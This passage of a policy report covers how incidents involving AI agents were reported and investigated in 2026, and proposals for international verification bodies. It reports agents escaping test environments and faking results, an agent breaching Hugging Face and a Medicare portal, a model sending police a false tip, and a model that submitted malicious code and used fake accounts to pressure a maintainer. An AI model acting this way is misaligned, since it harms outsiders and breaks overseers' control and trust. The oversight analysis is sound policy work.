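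All three state laws are therefore weak on the two factors that most affect whether an inquiry takes place. The reporter gains little from reporting and risks a lawsuit. It can also avoid an inquiry by deciding that the incident falls below the threshold, so the duty to report is less automatic than aviation's trigger, which works because everyone can see a crash.

### Notification in Europe

OpenAI notified the EU authorities about the breach, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The EU defines an incident more broadly than California does, because serious harm to property is enough to qualify. OpenAI has also signed the EU's code of practice, which specifically covers cybersecurity breaches.

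It remains unclear whether the law required a notification. The duty to report applies once a company has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI said that the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it never meant to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did release, was also involved. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model falls outside the law. If unreleased models are exempt, the rules miss a risky stage of development, because developers test their most capable models before release, sometimes with the safeguards turned off.

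Later cases were no clearer. OpenAI filed a formal EU report about the German wiki, but the European Commission would not say when, so outsiders cannot tell whether the report met the "without undue delay" standard. Reuters found that the company's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before they made it public. In the RubyGems case, OpenAI was in contact with the EU's AI Office but sent no formal report, a Commission spokesperson told the news site Euractiv. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

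Unlike the American states, the AI Office does not have to wait for a report. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models and require companies to reduce risks (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also interview employees, and has set up a channel for whistleblowers (Fortune, 2026).

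By mid-October the AI Office had used the first of these powers. It sent questions to OpenAI about Hugging Face, and to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, about tests in which a model had gained access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient.

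This resembles the way the World Health Organization asks a government about an outbreak reported in the press. No other company has to make an accusation, and the developer cannot stop the questions, although it may contest whether the law applies. So the EU's rules come closest, of those in force, to the procedures that states use often. But the office is a regulator that can fine the company it questions, so companies will probably answer as cautiously as they would a prosecutor.

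### No public count of reports

By early December 2026, neither California nor the European Commission had published how many reports it had received. California exempts the reports from its public records law, so journalists cannot request them. The state does require an anonymised annual summary from 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

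The number of incidents is only partly known. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in May 2026 METR documented 44 cases in which agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had knowingly acted against their users' intentions. The cases included escapes from test environments and faked results. Most of them probably did too little damage for any of the laws to cover them, so the figure cannot be used to calculate a reporting rate. But it suggests that if no incidents were reported, the laws' thresholds would be a more likely reason than good behaviour by the systems.

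### Late discovery and self-investigation

In July 2026 an Anthropic model under test sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The police criticised the delay of about two months. Better monitoring would have shortened it more than a reporting deadline would have. A deadline like California's would hardly have helped, because it counts from when the developer discovers the incident, and most of the delay came before that.

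The Australian government also learned late, in September, that in June an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A rule based on harm would probably not have covered the breach.

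A government body can also investigate itself. In July the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, ran a hacking test on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the usual safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute found no resulting harm.

In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Its staff had replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, but the model attacked just as often. Only someone with access to the model could have made this valuable finding. Anthropic published its own assessment and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Both publications were frank, but the institute had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model, and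 nobody independent examined how much each had contributed. The incident would probably not have counted under California's law either, because the model deceived an outsider and the law covers only deception of the developer.

### The federal definition of a control incident

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load and the model found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing the disclosure process.

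Soon afterwards, three federal agencies (the standards institute NIST, the cyber defence agency CISA and the National Security Agency) published voluntary guidance. According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures that its operator uses to limit the task or keep humans in charge. The definition includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company, but excludes those in which an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving.

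The guidance also covers control near misses, which are events that did not become incidents but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies can share information about both incidents and near misses with the three agencies. Under the guidance, they should preserve evidence, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, look for root causes, and strengthen their controls before they restart a system.

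This definition fits the events of 2026 much better than the state laws do. It would cover the Hugging Face breach and the visa applications without anyone having to prove deception or estimate the risk of mass death. Sharing a near miss through a regular channel also implies less guilt than reporting a catastrophe. The International Atomic Energy Agency finds complementary access easier to request than a special inspection for the same reason.

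However, neither the guidance nor the White House's demand creates an independent inquiry. The guidance is voluntary, and the developer decides whether an action was "significant". The United States has no general federal AI law, so the White House's stricter-sounding demand relies mostly on companies wanting to stay on good terms with the government.

### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI, a research group on AI policy, made seven recommendations in September 2026. The table pairs each with a problem from that year's incidents.

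| Recommendation | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | State laws mostly cover actual harm |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test |
| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | OpenAI decided what outside researchers could examine |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent acted | Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it |
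| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators depend on whatever records a company keeps |
| Try out legal protection for early, candid reports | A report can become evidence in a lawsuit |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out and share the lessons | EU rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely |

The third recommendation would change the most, because it takes the decision about an inquiry away from the developer. But somebody would still have to decide which incidents are "sufficiently serious". If the developer decides that, it still controls whether it is investigated. Aviation avoids this problem by defining an accident by its physical results, such as a death or a missing aircraft. The nearest equivalent for AI might be an agent's unauthorised access to someone else's computer, which is much harder to dispute than "deception".

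The fourth and fifth recommendations matter because investigators have to be able to find out what happened. Wijk and colleagues had detailed records, but they acknowledged that their data missed a small part of the agents' activity. There was also too much for three people to read, so they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

METR says a full investigation would need outside experts who can run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. It estimates that this could take weeks or months, and suggests a shorter first inquiry to establish the basic facts. The six days at OpenAI were a first inquiry by that standard.

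### Proposals for a federal investigator

In September 2026 a group of experts called for a new federal agency to investigate AI incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) quotes the argument that the harms have been limited so far but "luck is no substitute for the law". The usual model for such an agency is the National Transportation Safety Board, the American air accident investigator.

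An agency like that would have the features that best explain why investigative bodies get used. It would not need a company's invitation or an accusation from a competitor or victim, and it could start work automatically after a defined incident. It would be weaker at finding out about incidents. The transportation board learns of a crash within hours, whereas an AI agency might hear about an internal escape only if the developer noticed and reported it. It would therefore depend on a broad reporting rule, or on whistleblowers and outside researchers.

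Congress has not created such an agency, and opponents in the Senate blocked a bill for an AI Safety Board. In November, members of both parties introduced a bill to create a board that would review cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). The bill came amid a series of technology outages, and the new board would in effect replace the Cyber Safety Review Board, whose members the Trump administration removed in 2025.

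A board created by statute would be harder to abolish than the Cyber Safety Review Board was. But the statute would also have to define which incidents the board must review and let it compel evidence. Otherwise, officials could still pass over an important case, as they did with SolarWinds, and companies could still refuse to cooperate. Members from rival AI developers would also have conflicts of interest, as some of the old board's private members did.

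### Liability, trade secrets and too many reports

Lawyers' most obvious worry is liability. A candid report describes what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to know exactly the same things. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This is only modest protection, because a court may still be able to use the facts in the report. GovAI's proposed safe harbour, a rule that shields those who report early and honestly, would go further. But it could stop victims from recovering their losses, so it makes more sense for near misses than for incidents with victims.

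Developers also worry about trade secrets, but the METR investigation suggests that this problem is manageable. OpenAI let the researchers read more than a thousand unredacted records, but limited how many passages of the agents' reasoning they could quote directly and hid some figures. The public still learned how the agents had organised the attack and why. OpenAI made the redactions itself, which was a weakness. Under a legal scheme, an official could decide disputes over what to withhold.

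Confidentiality rules can also be too strict. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws restrict what officials may share from companies' assessments of their internal models, even with other parts of government. A warning could then reach only a state agency that lacks the staff to act on it.

A third objection is that broad rules would produce more reports than officials can use. The California emergency office told Mission Local that the state's law was never meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. Regulators also have limited staff. The EU's AI Office was adding 38 people in mid-2026 to monitor companies around the world. Arnold and Llerena reply that a rule can be broad if each report is short. They suggest a brief notice at first, followed by details once the company has dealt with the emergency or when officials ask, and periodic summaries for less urgent events.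 They would keep narrow definitions for the more burdensome duties. Short reports would also help with vague legal terms, which companies have complained about in Europe (DLA Piper (2025)), because a report filed by mistake would take little work.

Reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a company must report whatever a risk assessment finds but doesn't have to assess thoroughly, not looking closely is safer for the company. Arnold and Llerena would therefore set minimum requirements for the assessments. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with voluntary investigations. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. Investigators with a legal right of entry would not face this pressure because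 they would not depend on invitations.

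## Proposed international bodies to verify AI agreements

No AI treaty gives a government the right to an investigation of an incident that began in another country. In 2025 and 2026, governments and researchers proposed several steps towards a verification body, an organisation that checks whether the parties to an agreement keep it. The proposals range from one clause in a declaration to a draft treaty with numerical limits. Most give far more detail on what inspectors would monitor than on who could send or stop them.

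### Calls and declarations in 2026

On 21 September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents, and asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems reached certain capabilities. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Singapore and Kenya, but not the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are based.

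In October, about 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). The body would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a list of serious incidents (Τσαϊλάρη, *400 επιστήμονες του κλάδου ζητούν εποπτικό φορέα για τον έλεγχο της AI*, 2026). Their letter also pressed for companies to make AI breaches public (Nichols, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, 2026). The body could hardly enforce containment standards without finding out who had broken them, so the proposal implies some power to investigate.

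The Paris Call followed on 9 November. The text published by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine political leaders and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, as signatories. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron of France put the total at 18 state and government leaders and 11 AI company leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The signatories committed to information sharing and early warning. On incidents, however, they only recognised "the value" of sharing timely information and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". No signatory can make another answer questions or admit investigators. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026). Governments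 did promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could reveal an incident without the company's help.

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", and that AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). He did not propose a procedure for requesting an inquiry. His term ends in December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

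In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly with headquarters in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it as a place to coordinate rules and help developing countries use AI, not as an inspectorate. In the United States, President Donald Trump brought technology executives together in September 2026 to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

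None of these initiatives has created a power to investigate, though the leaders' September statement and the researchers' letter envisage an institution that might have one.

### Three designs

The best-known idea for such a body is an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty", which would require outside audits of large models and a pause if the risk was unacceptable. The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which contains a draft treaty that would stop countries from building superintelligent AI. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that believes such AI would probably kill everyone.

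| | IAEA for AI, if it copied the IAEA's rules | Conditional AI safety treaty | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine monitoring | Declared data centres and chips | Large models, their developers and cloud computing | Chips, medium-sized training runs and researchers |
| Who can request a special or challenge inspection | The agency's head | Not specified | Member states, with the Executive Council's approval |
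| Who can block it | In practice, the inspected state | Not specified | On the face of the text, the United States or China |
| Access | Declared sites, and others if the state cooperates | Data centres, the inner workings of models, companies' safety procedures | Data centres, code, training data, saved models and staff |
| After a refusal | A finding of non-compliance and referral to the Security Council | Left to states | No permission to train, then sanctions or stronger action |

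Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" vary, but according to Wasil, they usually describe an institution that would set safety standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI. Some would have it track advanced chips as the IAEA tracks uranium. It could also run an emergency centre like the IAEA's, which passes on information during a nuclear accident and helps countries request help.

An AI agency of this kind could raise questions itself, as the IAEA does, so no government would have to accuse another. For example, if it noticed that a data centre was using much more electricity than its declared work required, it could ask for an explanation and a short visit, like the IAEA's complementary access.

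An AI agency copied directly from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) would fail to police the leading AI powers, the countries it would most need to inspect. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspection only of countries without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspectors at civilian plants voluntarily. The IAEA also refers violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto any action against itself.

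The **conditional AI safety treaty** would cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would choose the threshold and examine each model at intervals during development. Some tests could require access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and management. Cloud companies would report how much computing their customers used. If an institute found an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to make the developer pause.

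Scholefield and colleagues include both routine and challenge inspections in their proposal, and suggest that an international institution carry them out to reduce suspicion between states. But they do not settle who could request or refuse an inspection, and they leave enforcement to governments. A treaty could therefore provide for "challenge inspections" but let the host government decide whether they go ahead, which would make them much weaker than the chemical weapons procedure of the same name.

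Relying on national institutes is another weakness. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own countries, so other governments would have to trust the results. An institute can also be a party to an incident, as Britain's was in July 2026.

Their survey of verification methods explains why the treaty is stronger on monitoring than on inquiry. They consider customs and financial data the most feasible method, followed by remote sensing, inspections and finally monitoring devices built into chips. The easier methods can show where the chips are and roughly how much power they use, but not what instructions a company gave an agent or why the agent broke into a computer. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that outsiders can verify and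 audit limits on both the development and deployment of advanced models.

MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, which is less than developers used for some models in 2025. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need permission. Governments would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) into declared facilities. They would update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

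A developer seeking permission to train would have to show the treaty's technical body all its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing. The body could ask for saved copies of the model during training, but inspectors could not take data away. The two countries could also interview researchers while the researchers' own governments watched, and could place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff.

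The draft models its challenge inspections on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it, whereas the draft requires its own Executive Council to approve each one. That Council would at first consist only of the United States and China. Its "proactive" decisions require consensus, and approving an inspection is presumably one of them, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Other governments might be invited to join the Council's discussions, but they would have no vote.

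The two countries would probably not join without a veto, and each would still have its own intelligence agencies and its inspectors at declared sites. But a veto would do the most damage when one side suspected a secret data centre, which is the main reason to have challenge inspections.

The draft deals better with refusals at declared sites. If a developer withholds data, the technical body can refuse permission for the training run. The inspected party therefore needs something from the inspectors, whereas Syria could keep the IAEA out of its suspected nuclear sites without giving up anything it wanted from the agency. The draft also treats unauthorised development above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so the accused cannot benefit from uncertainty about the purpose of the work.

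### How AI differs from chemical and nuclear sites

Governments usually run secret weapons programmes, but private companies run most advanced AI and hold the evidence when something goes wrong. This makes an inspection request less hostile, because a government can ask about a company's system without accusing the other government of anything. But the host government then has to make the company cooperate. The company may object in court that inspectors want its trade secrets, and a government that sees the company as a national asset may not press it very hard.

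The evidence is also easier to destroy. Traces of uranium survived for years in Syria, whereas a company can delete an AI agent's records in seconds, often under a routine schedule that nobody has to justify. A government that expects to find nothing has little reason to request an inquiry. But records that survive can be much more informative than dust from a factory. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, researchers could read the agents' own reasoning. A strict duty to keep records would therefore help an AI inquiry more than a similar duty would help a chemical inspection, and it would make governments more likely to request an inquiry.

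A company could transfer a copy of a trained model abroad and delete the original before inspectors reached its data centre. A nerve-agent plant is harder to move unnoticed, because moving it takes trucks that satellites may see. Large-scale training is also harder to hide than a trained model because it takes thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors could watch for it much as they watch nuclear plants.

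Designs based on chips are better suited to enforcing a limit on new models than to investigating an incident, because many incidents involve an agent that runs on an existing model, and a register of chips does not record what that agent did. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their draft concentrates on training and that controls on the use of trained models would have to be more invasive.

Harm from an AI agent can reach another country at once. This should make an investigative body less likely to go unused, because the affected country has its own damaged computers as evidence and a government that wants answers. It is more like an exporter facing a new tariff than a country that suspects a hidden stockpile. But it may not know who attacked it, or even that the attacker was an AI system, and it cannot file a request against an unknown country.

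The concentration of AI developers in a few countries has mixed effects on countries' willingness to request inspections. A country with no advanced AI industry has little reason to fear a counter-request, a fear that discourages many requests for chemical weapons inspections. But its hospitals and banks may depend on the accused country's models, and it may not want to risk losing them. Both problems are likely to be severe between the United States and China, because each has secrets to protect and can retaliate.

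Small countries may have more leverage as customers than as members of a treaty. At the Barbados summit, Prime Minister Mia Mottley was asked whether a leading AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in the country, and whether the government should be able to cut off the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and called the power to cut them off "a condition of the sale". allAfrica reported that Macron suggested making acceptance of the Paris Call's principles a condition of access to markets. A government could likewise require a company to consent in advance to an inquiry as a condition of sale or market access.

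### An incident between two states

Suppose a company in state A is testing an agent. The agent breaks into the hospital booking system of state B and deletes three weeks of appointments. B's technicians trace the intrusion to a cloud provider in A, but they cannot tell which customer was responsible or whether the attacker was a person. They could answer both questions with the agent's records, but the company deletes them after 30 days.

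Under a consent-based body, B asks A to agree to an inquiry. A might accept quickly, especially if its companies want to keep selling to B's hospitals. But it can instead ask for more evidence, dispute the investigators' mandate or say that its police are looking into the matter. After the Dogger Bank shooting, Britain and Russia both wanted an inquiry and still took nearly five weeks to agree on its terms. After a delay that long, the company in A would have deleted the records without breaking any rule.

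Even if A consents, it still has to force the company to cooperate. A government that lacks the power to do this cannot give that power to international investigators. B might receive a careful report that describes the damage to its hospitals but leaves out everything that happened inside the company.

Under a challenge procedure, A has accepted inspections in advance, and a council can stop B's request only by a large majority. B has better reasons to ask than most governments that suspect a secret weapons programme. The damage is real, so B would not look foolish if the inspection cleared A's company, and B can explain its suspicion without revealing a spy. The requester's formula is therefore more favourable to a request than it is for a hidden stockpile, unless B depends heavily on A's technology.

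However, the chemical weapons timetable would be too slow for AI inspections. A five-day delay is tolerable if chemical traces remain in the pipes, but it is far too long for computer records. The inspection request would have to oblige the company and the cloud provider to preserve everything relevant before the council met to consider stopping the inspection.

B would also have to describe what it wanted to inspect. A perimeter on a map would be of little use if the company stores its data in several buildings or countries. A better request would specify an account, a period and the types of record. B knows only the cloud provider, so the inspectors would first have to make the provider identify its customer. If the servers were in a third country, that country would have to cooperate too.

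MIRI's voting rule would change the outcome. A could block the request if it were the United States or China, and B would have no vote if it were neither country.

Suppose a treaty automatically triggers an inquiry whenever an AI agent gains unauthorised access to a public system in another country. The affected country does not have to accuse anyone, and the country the agent came from cannot decide that the incident is too minor. The next problem is who should lead the inquiry.

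Under aviation rules, the state where the accident happened leads the inquiry, which here would be B. That works for most crashes because the wreckage and the flight recorders are usually in the same country. Here the wreckage is in B, but the records equivalent to the flight recorders are in A. If A led the inquiry, it would control the evidence and could leave out awkward questions, as Iran did after shooting down flight PS752. A fairer division would let B lead but require A to secure the records at once and hand them over by a fixed date. A and the company could take part and comment on the draft report. To protect trade secrets, independent experts could read the records and tell B only what it needed to know.

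An automatic trigger also depends on somebody recognising the event. B knows only that a hacker has attacked its hospitals, and it might not learn for months that an AI agent was responsible, as happened to Australia in the Medicare breach. The company would therefore also need a duty to report, but that would not help if it failed to notice what its own agent had done. B would then have to complain in the ordinary way, so even a treaty with an automatic trigger would need a procedure for requests.

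### The case against copying these models

Many sceptics believe governments will agree to serious inspections only after a disaster. Wasil points out that the IAEA's founders could rely on broad agreement that nuclear weapons were dangerous, because the world had seen what they did in 1945. There is no such agreement about AI. Scholefield and colleagues accept that people may respond only to concrete harm. The history of earlier rules supports this view, since those on nuclear accidents followed Chernobyl and those on disease outbreaks followed SARS. The AI incidents of 2026, which did limited damage, have so far led to declarations.

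Scholefield and colleagues reply that governments should require incident reports now, so that smaller harms become visible and build support for a treaty. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not yet exist. They propose starting with transparency measures and adding more demanding rules in stages. They also argue that waiting for a disaster is unacceptable if the first one could leave no chance to recover.

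The sceptics are probably right about the timing, but that is a poor reason to delay drafting. Without the Hague convention, Britain and Russia would have had to invent an inquiry procedure in 1904 while their navies were on alert.

Another objection is that powerful countries will leave an agreement when it becomes inconvenient. The United States withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, two years after it took effect. Wasil answers that an AI agreement need not be permanent, and that even 10 or 30 years of restraint could give researchers time to make advanced AI safer. That argument is reasonable for a limit on development but weaker for an inquiry body, because a country is most likely to leave when it is accused, as North Korea threatened to do in 1993.

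Trade restrictions could make leaving an AI agreement more expensive. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Trager and others for an organisation that would certify countries' compliance with AI standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Scholefield and colleagues also cite research that found treaties more effective when they dealt with trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms. Such a scheme would put strong pressure on most countries, but probably much less on the United States or China, because other countries would have to give up American or Chinese AI products to enforce it.

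Technical progress could also defeat chip-based monitoring. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. Inspectors would therefore have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips to keep the same protection. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. A few years later, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers.

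MIRI proposes restricting the research that causes this progress, which would mean tracking scientists and punishing some kinds of work. Critics object that governments could abuse such powers. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more dangerously, in the hands of perhaps ten people or fewer. Their reply will persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence soon. An inquiry body that responds to incidents avoids most of the problem, because it starts work after harm or a near miss, however few chips were involved.

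Some researchers in Scholefield and colleagues' survey would rather not negotiate a treaty. They argue that ratification is too slow and rivalry between the United States, China and Europe too strong, so governments should build on existing organisations and voluntary standards. Some companies also prefer voluntary commitments. In September, Guterres warned that isolated pauses that nobody could verify would not solve the problem, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). But a voluntary arrangement can include verification if its members agree. The Paris signatories have not yet decided what their cooperation mechanism might do, and they could let an outside investigator see a company's records after an incident without waiting for a treaty.
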